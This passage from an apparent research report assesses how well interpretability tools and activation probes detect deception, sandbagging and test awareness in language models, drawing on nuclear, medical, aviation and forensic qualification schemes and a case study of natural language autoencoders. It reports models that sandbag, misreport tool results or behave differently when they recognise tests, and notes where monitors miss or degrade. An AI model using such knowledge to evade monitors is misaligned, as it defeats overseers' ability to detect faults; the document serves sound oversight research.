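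Because natural examples are lacking, Smith and colleagues considered using a model's written reasoning as ground truth. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But the test would then count deception only when the model had put it into words, and would label silent deception as honest. A probe could do well by detecting the language of scheming, which an ordinary text monitor can also do. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases will fail on strategic deception, though they don't claim that the detectors will. They think a developer needs such a check before it takes a costly step, such as pausing deployment, based on a detector alone.

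Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the 80 per cent carries over, and an even chance that the method is blind to natural faults, as in the last row. A clean audit then leaves a 6.3 per cent chance of a fault. Repeating the audit is little help, because a blind method will be blind again. However many clean results the developer collects, the probability never falls below

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3 per cent.

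After one good audit, the developer would gain much more from a second method with the same error rates but independent blind spots than from repeating the first. If each method had a sensitivity of 80 per cent, two clean results would leave about a 0.5 per cent chance of a problem.

### Does failing to find misalignment tell us little?

Neel Nanda argues that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that it is absent. Current tools make errors and miss things, and without ground truth researchers can't be sure how much they have missed. Models also seem to contain both some clean structure and a long tail of messy heuristics and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't certain. Anyone trying to prove that deception is absent would have to decide whether understanding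 99 per cent of the model is enough or whether they need to understand 99.99 per cent.

In the audit above, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by s/f, or 0.80/0.05 = 16, and raises the probability from 10 to 64 per cent. A clean result divides the odds by (1 − f)/(1 − s), or 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. This is weaker evidence than a flag, but would still be substantial if a developer's method really had 80 per cent sensitivity to natural faults.

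Nanda's claim fits the lower rows of the table better. With a sensitivity of 11 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a flag still multiplies the odds by 11, while a clean result divides them by only 1.1. His argument is therefore strongest where sensitivity is low or unknown, and the sensitivity for strategic deception is unknown. The argument could weaken if researchers found enough natural faults to test on.

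The claim that findings are informative also needs evidence. It depends on a low false-positive rate, and the human team in the sandbagging game wrongly accused all three innocent models. A method that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but its flags carry no information. Findings are still more informative than clean results in practice, because investigators can follow up a flag, for example by finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave, but can't follow up a clean result in the same way. Once they have confirmed the misbehaviour, the case against the model no longer depends on the method's error rates.

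Nanda mainly doubts that interpretability can provide high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. For a single clean audit to reduce the chance of a hidden fault from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a method would need a sensitivity of more than 99.1 per cent. To support that figure, it would need a perfect score on about 350 independent behaviours, 25 times as many as AuditBench has, all resembling natural faults. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several, which seems right for the foreseeable future.

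Developers must also test a method against models that know of it and might have learned to evade it.

### When the result is an explanation

Error rates are enough for a method that answers yes or no. A circuit or a labelled feature is an explanation, and it can be partly right. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating such results on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness.** Do the scores a method gives to parts of the model match what happens when researchers change those parts?
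- **Completeness.** How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
- **Stability.** Does the result survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt?
- **Causal validity.** Are the parts necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it?
- **Human interpretability.** Does the explanation help people predict what the model will do, or repair it?

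Most of these criteria have formulas. For causal validity, suppose a model deceives a simulated user in 90 per cent of tests. Disabling the supposed deception circuit lowers the rate to 18 per cent, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Disabling everything except the circuit gives a rate of 72 per cent, so its sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Specificity compares the effect of disabling the circuit on deception with the effect on other behaviours. If deception falls by 72 percentage points and two control behaviours change by 9 points each, specificity is 72/(72 + 9 + 9) = 0.8. If each control had also changed by 72 points, specificity would be 0.33, which would suggest that the model needs the circuit for many behaviours besides deception.

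Barez and colleagues propose that researchers state the model, layers and behaviour in advance and choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons. Researchers would then vary the seeds and settings, and report results on all five dimensions, including failures. Barez and colleagues present this as a starting point and acknowledge its drawbacks. Other metrics could be equally valid, thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies. A method can also do well on recalling facts but badly on reasoning.

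The framework also falls short for safety decisions because none of its five dimensions measures how often a method misses a fault or reports one that isn't there. A team could score well on all five for every circuit it published and still have no estimate of the method's sensitivity to use in the audit calculation. The framework is better suited to judging a particular finding, such as whether a circuit that an auditor has flagged really produces the deception.

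*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims from interpretability should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and gives an example from machine translation. English doesn't mark a doctor's gender but Spanish does, and a model that translates "the doctor" with a masculine word may be relying on a stereotype. Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If all the doctors in their examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first reading implies bias. Repeating the experiment on similar examples wouldn't show which reading is right. For that, the researchers need an example where the two readings predict different results, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

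Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none is reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. They consider probes reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders get the same "maybe" on those two standards but fail on reproducibility, partly because the concepts they recover depend on the data used to train them. Maps of a model's attention fail all three. These ratings are the team's judgement, not experimental results. Still, an outsider could easily enforce the demand for prediction by asking a developer to write down what its explanation implies about inputs nobody has tried yet.

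### When validation expires

Developers keep changing their models after testing a monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models from Google and Alibaba. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal data, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in up to 12 ways.

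Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the technique, and left about 14 per cent of probes with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan had defined in advance as unusable. Probes for personal data were affected most and those for unsafe requests least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between quantisation and fine-tuning. On one model with 3 billion parameters, training on refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 0.08 to 0.10. On a larger model, one such update, using only 256 examples, lowered it by 0.08.

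A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in a probe's sensitivity when it is used as an alarm. Over all of Duan's updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 of AUROC, but the median loss of sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent was 10 percentage points.

The percentages may not carry over to frontier models. Duan's 2,520 cases come from only two models and four kinds of probe, and two of the fine-tuning techniques caused failures in almost exactly the same cases, so the effective number of independent cases is much smaller. It still seems safe to conclude that fine-tuning should trigger a new validation by default, because a developer has to test its own probe to know whether it still works.

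Stale probes may be easy to repair. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of their accuracy, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Another correction, which needs no labelled examples, fixed all 111 stale probes in a targeted test. The developer would still need labelled examples to confirm that the correction had worked.

A validation result can also stop holding when the model stays the same. On AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10 per cent. On new tasks, with the same model and code, the actual rates were 18.7 and 20 per cent. An operator should expect similar drift when users start asking for different things.

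### Minimum evidence for each use

The table below is this report's own synthesis. Its case counts follow from the bounds above, but the error rates are judgements about what each use requires, and a developer facing a graver danger should require more evidence. Cases must be independent, so four versions of a behaviour count as one case unless there is evidence that a method's results on them are unrelated. None of the tests described so far on models with planted behaviours meets the standard for a claim of absence. Automated investigators could make such a test practical, but someone would first have to plant several times as many distinct behaviours as AuditBench contains and add models without planted behaviours.

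| Use | Sensitivity | False positives | Other evidence | When validation expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | No minimum, and an empty search counts for nothing | Low enough that checking the leads is worth the time | A null test, an independent check of every lead, and a record of how many were right | When few leads prove right; the record starts again with each new model |
| Alarm | 29 cases of the danger in question, all flagged, or 46 with one miss (supports 90%) | About 3,000 harmless tasks with no false alarm (supports 0.1%), counted per task and drawn from realistic use | A threshold fixed before the test, a second check on flags, and trials against models that know of the alarm | After any fine-tuning or a marked change in use; after quantisation, a quick recheck |
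| Claim of absence | 59 behaviours, planted in several ways, all found, or 93 with one miss (supports 95%), plus any natural faults available | 59 innocent models, none flagged (supports 5%) | Blind trials with the investigators who will do the real audit, a different kind of test with its own clean result, trials against models that know of the method, and a statement of what the search covered | The claim covers only the exact model examined; the method needs new validation after any fine-tuning and for every new base model |

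## Who vouches for safety instruments in other fields?

Even if researchers agreed on how much evidence an interpretability method needs, someone would still have to produce it, check it, and accept it. Other fields have already divided these jobs for their own instruments. The closest parallel is nuclear inspection, where inspectors look for hidden flaws in components they can't cut open, and prove their skill on specimens with planted flaws.

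### Why written rules failed in nuclear inspection

Nuclear plants use ultrasound to look for cracks in pipes and pressure vessels. An inspector sends pulses of sound into the metal and has to work out which echoes come from cracks and which from harmless features, such as the shape of a weld. In 1970 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first code for inspecting plants in service. The code prescribed how to calibrate the equipment, which angles to use and which echoes to record. According to *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2013), nobody had measured how well inspectors who followed these rules could find cracks.

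Trials between 1971 and 1978 gave the first evidence that the inspection procedures were less reliable than experts believed. In 1975, the NRC shut down every boiling water reactor in the country for inspection because of leaking cracks. In the early 1980s, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed an improved procedure and trained teams of inspectors to use it, but blind tests showed little improvement. The researchers concluded that no written procedure could describe precisely how to tell a crack from a harmless echo.

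In 1984 the NRC proposed that inspectors instead demonstrate what they could find. Industry representatives agreed that inspections had to improve but asked the NRC to let ASME's committees write the requirements. ASME published them in 1989 as Appendix VIII to its code, and the NRC made them mandatory ten years later.

Inspectors could follow the 1970 code exactly and still miss a leaking pipe. For the same reason, a standard should not tell developers which interpretability method and settings to use before anyone has measured how often the method works.

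### What American inspectors have to pass

Appendix VIII has separate requirements for the procedure, the equipment and the people. The hardest test is for the procedure, which has to find every flaw in a blind set of 30 or more. In practice the set can approach 100. A score of 30 out of 30 supports a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent, by the formula for perfect scores in the previous section. The approval covers named equipment and, for computer-based systems, a particular software version. After a revision, the owner has to retest the system on a smaller set of flaws or show by analysis that the change does no harm.

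Tests for individual inspectors are shorter, partly because realistic specimens are expensive. If an inspector finds a share p of all cracks, the chance of finding at least c out of m is

P(pass) = Σ (from k = c to m) C(m, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

An inspector who finds half of all cracks has a 19 per cent chance of passing a test that requires four out of five. Requiring five out of five cuts this to 3 per cent, but also fails almost a quarter of inspectors who find 95 per cent of cracks. With ten cracks and a pass mark of eight, the weaker inspector passes about 5 per cent of the time and the better one 99 per cent. Candidates also examine sound welds, so someone who called every weld cracked would find all the flaws and still fail.

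ASME's task group accepted short tests because candidates would already have training and field experience, and would be using a procedure that had passed the larger test. The NRC warns that this reasoning no longer holds if people can take the test regardless of experience. Retakes cause a similar problem. Given three attempts at the four-out-of-five test, the weak inspector would have about a 45 per cent chance of passing at least once. A developer gets the same advantage by trying several versions of a probe on the same few planted-behaviour models and reporting the best result.

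The industry runs these tests itself. US utilities fund the programme, and a centre at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, administers it. The NRC notes that the ASME code places no requirements on the administrator. Even so, inspectors improved, with higher detection rates for cracks in stainless steel pipes in the programme's results up to 2001 than in three earlier trials, the first in 1981, even when the results include candidates who failed. The figures come from different exercises, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

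Inspections under the new system still missed cracks. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, workers preparing to reinforce a weld found five cracks that an ultrasonic inspection had failed to detect. The NRC points to the design of the probe, the use of manual inspection, the quality of the written justification and the way the plant used a mock-up of the weld. The test specimens also concentrated on cracks that form in service and did not address flaws left inside the metal during manufacture. Inspectors appear to have mistaken some of these manufacturing flaws for new cracks, which led to expensive and unnecessary repairs. The human team in the sandbagging game made a similar mistake when it accused models that were odd but not sandbagging.

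### How the European scheme divides the work

In Europe, a separate qualification body decides whether an inspection system is good enough for its stated purpose. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) divides the work among four parties in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). The plant operator specifies the component, the flaws that matter and the detection rate it needs. The inspection company carries out the inspection and often writes the procedure. The qualification body assesses the evidence, plans any trials and issues certificates. The regulator sets or reviews the basic requirements and decides whether to approve the inspection. Where the law requires qualification, a certificate supports the case for approval but isn't itself approval.

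ENIQ allows the qualification body to be an independent third party, a permanent and independent unit within the operator's company, or a panel assembled for one job. A body inside the company needs a quality system that guarantees its independence from commercial and operational considerations.

Test specimens can include only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, so ENIQ combines trials with a "technical justification", a written case that draws on physics, mathematical models, laboratory work and field experience. It has to explain why a method that found the flaws in the specimens would also find the other flaws it is meant to detect. Trials often concentrate on the flaws that are likely, based on physics, to be hardest to find.

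ENIQ recommends testing the procedure and equipment in open trials, where inspectors have to explain their results in full, and testing the inspectors separately in blind trials. Separating the tests makes it easier to tell whether the method or the inspector was at fault if an inspection fails. Invigilators watch blind trials continuously, and inspectors can't take data away or practise on the same specimens beforehand. If the qualification body plans to reuse the specimens, it doesn't reveal where the flaws were, even after the trial.

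Two of ENIQ's rules would disqualify many present uses of interpretability. A procedure is suitable for qualification only if it describes every decision step in detail, because otherwise the result could depend too much on the expert who interprets it. Browsing sparse autoencoder features for anything suspicious would fail this requirement. ENIQ also distinguishes flaws already found in similar components, flaws engineers have reason to expect, and cases where nobody can specify what type of flaw to look for or where. It considers qualification impossible in the last case. By that standard, a developer could seek qualification for a probe that detects false claims to have run code, since researchers have confirmed examples, but not for a general search for anything wrong with a model.

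The scheme leaves much to judgement. *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology*, published by the European Commission's research service, notes that ENIQ gives no explicit guidance on how to weigh the technical justification against the trial results. Two competent qualification bodies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Inspection companies have also begun to use machine learning to analyse ultrasonic data, which makes physical reasoning less useful. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) relies more on experiments to justify such a system. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial on data new to the system, and counts flaws that were rare in the training data among the hardest cases. It would qualify only software that has stopped learning. It says qualification is necessary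 even when a person makes the final decision, because the software's output may influence that person.

After a system is qualified, operators can watch for trouble by tracking its false alarms. Most of the metal they inspect is sound, so if the system performs badly on unfamiliar data, the first sign will probably be that it flags more harmless echoes. The same should often be true of a probe run on millions of ordinary conversations. However, false alarms would not increase if the probe stopped responding to anything.

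### Medical measurements and their context of use

Drug companies often measure a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood or a feature of a scan, in place of an outcome that would take years to observe. They have to persuade the regulator that the biomarker means what they think it means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines qualification in *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* as a conclusion that people can rely on a tool for a specific interpretation within a stated context of use. Once a tool is qualified, any company can use it for that purpose, generally without asking the FDA to reconsider it.

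Whoever wants the qualification produces the evidence, and the FDA both checks it and decides whether to accept it. Applicants submit a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, then the full evidence. The work is often too much for one organisation, so the FDA encourages companies and non-profits to share data and costs. FDA (2026) guidance excludes biomarkers that are useful only for a company's internal decisions. The equivalent for interpretability would be to let researchers use any method to find leads, and to require qualification only when a developer offers the result to a regulator as evidence.

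The process is slow. Of the 61 biomarker projects that had entered the programme by July 2025, only 8 had qualified and about half had not progressed beyond the letter of intent, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026). The group campaigns for reform and drew on advice from drug companies, which would benefit from a quicker process, but these counts come from public records. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports three more qualifications in the last two months of 2025, including one for an AI system that measures liver disease in tissue samples and one for bone density that came almost a year later than expected.

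Many companies avoid the programme by asking the FDA to accept a biomarker for one drug. This can be faster and keeps their data private, but the next company may have to justify the same biomarker again. Friends of Cancer Research also blames weak incentives, because those who pay for qualification produce evidence that their competitors can use. An AI developer that paid to validate a public method would face the same problem.

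Reuse would be harder in AI because a probe validated on one model may not work on the next. A regulator might still qualify the procedure for building and testing the probe and ask for a short test on each new model.

### Aviation's rules for software tools

Aircraft manufacturers use software tools to write and check the code that flies a plane. Their standard, DO-178C, rates flight software from level A, where a failure would be most serious, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The effort required to qualify a tool depends on this rating and on how the tool could cause harm. Qualification is meant to ensure that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*).

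A tool that generates flight code could insert an error, so for level A software it needs the strictest of five qualification levels. A tool that only checks code could miss an error but not create one, so it usually needs the least strict level. For level A and B software, a checking tool needs a level one step stricter if the manufacturer also uses its clean result to justify skipping another check. Pothon explains that this use removes one of the several layers of checking the standard relies on. A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output.

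These distinctions fit interpretability well. A method that suggests leads needs little qualification because people check every lead. A developer that cites a clean white-box audit as a reason to run fewer behavioural tests removes a layer of checking, so it should meet a higher standard than a developer that runs the audit in addition to those tests. Steering a model while it serves users would need the strictest qualification because a badly chosen steering vector could introduce a new fault.

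In aviation, the toolmaker tests a software tool against written requirements, and the manufacturer tests it again in the environment where it will run. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) makes the applicant responsible for producing the evidence and providing it if the FAA asks. If the tool or its environment changes, the applicant must analyse the effects. This works because a manufacturer can specify what a tool such as a code checker should do. Researchers can't yet write equally clear requirements for a detector of strategic deception.

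### Error rates in forensic science

In many forensic disciplines, the instrument is an expert who judges whether two fingerprints match or whether a particular gun fired a bullet. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed these disciplines in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report distinguished whether a method is valid in principle from whether an examiner applied it reliably in a particular case. For methods that rely on judgement, the council wanted several independent studies in which examiners compared samples whose true source the researchers knew. It did not accept experience, professional certification or confidence as substitutes for measured error rates.

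Fingerprint analysis met this standard, but with more errors than many jurors would expect. In a study by the FBI, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 relevant comparisons, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. A study by another crime laboratory gave an upper bound of 1 in 18. The advisers found only one suitable study of firearms analysis, which was too few, and concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from valid.

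US courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century before the FBI published its study in 2011. The advisers could not impose their standard, because judges decide what evidence to admit. The Department of Justice also declined to adopt their recommendations on admissibility. Demanding error rates is much easier before institutions depend on a method, and they do not yet depend on interpretability.

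| Instrument | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who accepts it | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic inspection in Europe | Plant operator and inspection company | Qualification body | Operator, regulator or both | Technical justification, with open or blind trials as needed |
| Ultrasonic inspection in the US | Plant owners and inspection companies | Test centre funded by utilities | NRC, through its regulations | Blind trials on planted flaws |
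| Biomarkers | Companies and research partnerships | FDA | FDA | Studies for a stated context of use |
| Aviation software tools | Toolmaker and aircraft manufacturer | The manufacturer, with FAA review | FAA | Tests against written requirements |
| Forensic comparison, as the advisers proposed | Researchers with no stake in the result | Other scientists | Judges | Studies with known answers |

### What carries over to interpretability

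The nuclear trials offer the most to copy. An organisation testing an interpretability method could state in advance which behaviours the method must detect, mix models that have planted behaviours with models that don't, and keep the answers from the investigators. It could also test the method and the investigators separately, because in AuditBench some tools produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use.

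A crack in steel, however, gives the same echo whether or not the inspector is being tested, while an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Nuclear test centres keep their specimens secret so that inspectors can't memorise them. AI test centres would also have to keep theirs out of the data that developers use to train new models. This secrecy conflicts with the FDA's practice of making qualified tools public, although a test centre could publish its procedure and error rates without releasing the test models.

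Engineers also understand the physics of flaws in metal. They can explain why a small crack at an awkward angle reflects less sound, and so choose a few difficult specimens to represent many easier ones. Researchers have no comparable theory of which deceptive behaviours are hardest to detect. Activation oracles, for example, found the same planted quirks far more often in some models than in others. Until such a theory exists, interpretability needs more test cases than nuclear inspection does, and the results support narrower conclusions.

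Nuclear engineers can also cut a specimen open to confirm what was inside. AI researchers can already examine every number in a network, but they can't tell from this whether the model is deceptive.

Finally, the nuclear industry had fifteen years between the NRC's first draft and its mandatory rule, and most of the reactors the rule covered were already running when the process began. AI developers release new models within months of each other, so by the time a year-long test certified a method for one model, few people would still be using that model. Any workable scheme would have to do the slow work in advance, such as building test models and examining auditors, and leave only a short test for each release.

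### Five criteria for a voucher

ENIQ's guidance for qualification bodies describes how to be "impartial, independent of operational pressures, competent and reliable". These qualities, together with the difficulties in the other fields, suggest five criteria for judging anyone who vouches for an interpretability method:

- **Competence.** Has the voucher shown, on cases with known answers, that it can tell a working method from a broken one? The forensic advisers were right not to accept experience as a substitute.
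- **Access.** Can it run its own tests on the exact method and model in question? European qualification bodies can require more information from the operator, and the FAA can ask an applicant for any evidence behind its claims.
- **Independence.** Would it lose money, work or standing by reporting that the method failed? This is a matter of degree, and a separate unit within a company can have more independence than an outside firm with only one client.
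- **Accountability for error.** If the voucher is wrong, will anyone find out, and will it bear some of the cost? A European plant operator remains responsible for its inspections even after a qualification body has certified them, so it can't use the certificate to shift the blame.
- **Speed.** Can it finish before the decision, and repeat the work when the model changes?

These criteria often conflict. The American test centre has the specimens and expertise to examine inspectors, but the utilities that pay for it also want their inspectors to pass. The FDA is independent of the companies that apply to it, but many of them find it too slow. An independent researcher is free to publish unfavourable results but may have no access to the instrument.

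Good test design can make up for some of these weaknesses. The American centre has little room to favour the utilities because ASME sets the pass marks and the centre knows exactly where the flaws are. An auditor who writes a general opinion on whether a method seems sound has far more room to be lenient, so the auditor's independence matters more.

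## Can a developer vouch for its own methods?

A developer can vouch for an interpretability method through self-assessment, in which the people who built the method test it and report the results, or through an internal red team of other employees.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a good case for judging whether a developer can vouch for its own methods, because Anthropic developed the method, tested it, used it in audits before releasing models, and then gave outsiders enough material to run their own tests.

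### How an NLA learns to describe activations

In an NLA, one copy of the target model (the verbaliser) describes an activation in English, and another (the reconstructor) turns the description back into an activation. The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token. Researchers replace the numbers for that token with the activation, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.

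An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on example summaries. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the pair typically recovers 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

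Reinforcement learning then raises that figure to between 60 and 80 per cent. For each activation h, the verbaliser writes several explanations, and each explanation z earns a reward based on

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The verbaliser learns to write explanations that earn more, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned by imitation.

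This formula includes no term for truth, or even for English, so the pair could earn high rewards by developing a private code. In some early runs without the imitation stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The imitation stage and the penalty keep the explanations readable, but imitation adds its own bias. Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so the verbaliser starts out copying another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente's team acknowledges this bias but did not study it carefully.

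Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. A shelf mark similarly identifies a library book without describing its contents. False statements can also help the reconstruction. If a text is about Korean royal records, an explanation that names a chronicle the text never mentions may still steer the reconstructor towards the right topic.

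*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures this gap on one released NLA, using the reconstructor to score how well different accounts fit an activation. The NLA's own account scored higher than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a version of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, across 35 cases. With so few cases, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the true figure could be no better than chance. The test also assumes that the original accounts were true. Still, it is close to the choice an investigator faces, since two explanations of a model's behaviour may differ only in whether the model meant to deceive.

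### What Anthropic's own tests measured

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though on one test the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent. They note that a language model reading the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that training makes the explanations more informative, but not that the explanations reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

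Other tests looked for specific faults. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstructions, which is good evidence that the explanations are not written in a private code. But the verbaliser makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training does not reduce that rate. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recur at neighbouring tokens. These results all concern claims that anyone could check by reading the text. The tests cannot provide the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which is what an investigator would most like to know.

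The team's most ambitious measurement was whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They counted a transcript as "aware" if the explanation of any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked the measurement with three comparisons where the model's suspicion should differ. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The measurement generally changed as expected in all three.

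On ordinary internal coding work, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the false-positive rate on such work could be as high as 12 per cent. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, however, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

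Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that all three comparisons would come out the same way if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial. A model could notice stilted wording without concluding that it was being tested, and only that conclusion would give it a reason to behave better than usual.

In the last test, an AI agent investigated the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to please its reward model. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. Sparse autoencoders did not help. But Anthropic's researchers already knew the answer, and this influenced two of their choices. They trained the NLA on a layer where colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer, at the depth the team used for its other tests, often mentioned the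 model's individual biases but never the reward model. The team also added a clause to the grading rubric that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because it thought the old rubric undervalued it.

Both choices are defensible, and the paper discloses them. But an investigator examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The test also included no innocent model, so it gives no false-positive rate.

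### How the team corroborated its findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of the four leads below by other means. The first two come from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, and the other two from later demonstrations on the same model.

| Behaviour | Lead from the explanations | How the team checked it | Obstacle to an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had decided that the user's first language was Russian | Changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne" and still got Russian, then found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | Needs Anthropic's training data |
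| The model reported 491 when a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and used that answer | Estimated which internal features had influenced the answer | Needs Claude's activations |
| The model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones | It knew that its instructions rewarded even numbers | Changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than random steering did | The behaviour did not appear on Anthropic's public service |
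| The model ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme a line ahead | Changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which worked about half the time | Needs Claude's activations |

The Russian case is the most convincing because the explanations led to a fault in the data that people could see. The check on the rigged tool is weaker because it relies on sparse autoencoder features, so an error in those features could make a wrong explanation look right. In the last two cases, steering shows that something in the activations influenced the answer, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show whether the model held a belief about its reward or was just representing its instructions.

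A reader still has to trust Anthropic's selection of cases. All four leads were right, but the team doesn't report how many others it followed up and found wrong. This is the most important figure for a method that generates leads, and the team could collect it by keeping a log.

Readers of the release documents had even less information. Anthropic described the Russian replies and the misreported tool results in its system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, three months before it published the paper on NLAs.

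### What happened when others could test NLAs

Anthropic released its training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with NLAs already trained for several open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public website, built with Anthropic, where anyone can try them. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took Anthropic a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, so a well-funded university laboratory could repeat the process. The release lets outsiders test the general method, but it doesn't let them check the findings about Claude.

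Some of the results support Anthropic. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

The most informative negative result came from people with a stake in the method. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misreads a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when a function's inputs are named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they are renamed "a" and "b". AI agents read the original transcript and estimated how likely such an edit was to change the behaviour. Some could also use an NLA,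 an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions, across two target models and agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA explicitly named the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. This suggests that NLAs are better at revealing what a model represents than why it acts as it does. It doesn't show that they are useless in an audit, because an investigator with access to the model could try the edit directly.

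Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles, and his three co-authors, all at Anthropic, had helped develop NLAs. They published a null result about their own tools. This counts against the suspicion that developers report only successes, although we still don't know what else remains unpublished.

Three months later, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) raised a problem with reconstruction, the measure Anthropic uses to track training. Bazzani was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Mossing had worked on the original paper. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B and tested them repeatedly during training. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when the author of a text had lived. A developer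 that used reconstruction to decide when to stop training could end up with a less useful tool.

Bazzani and Mossing also found a partial remedy for false claims. In a short final stage of training, they rewarded statements that a second model could verify and penalised false ones, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague.

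Methods should develop this way, but Anthropic had already used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 by the time these tests appeared.

### How far to trust a self-assessment

Developers have clear advantages in competence, access and speed. Only someone with access to Anthropic's training data could have traced the Russian replies to their cause, and Anthropic's team did so while the model was still in development. The team also knew details that an outsider might take months to learn, such as how much the results depend on the layer.

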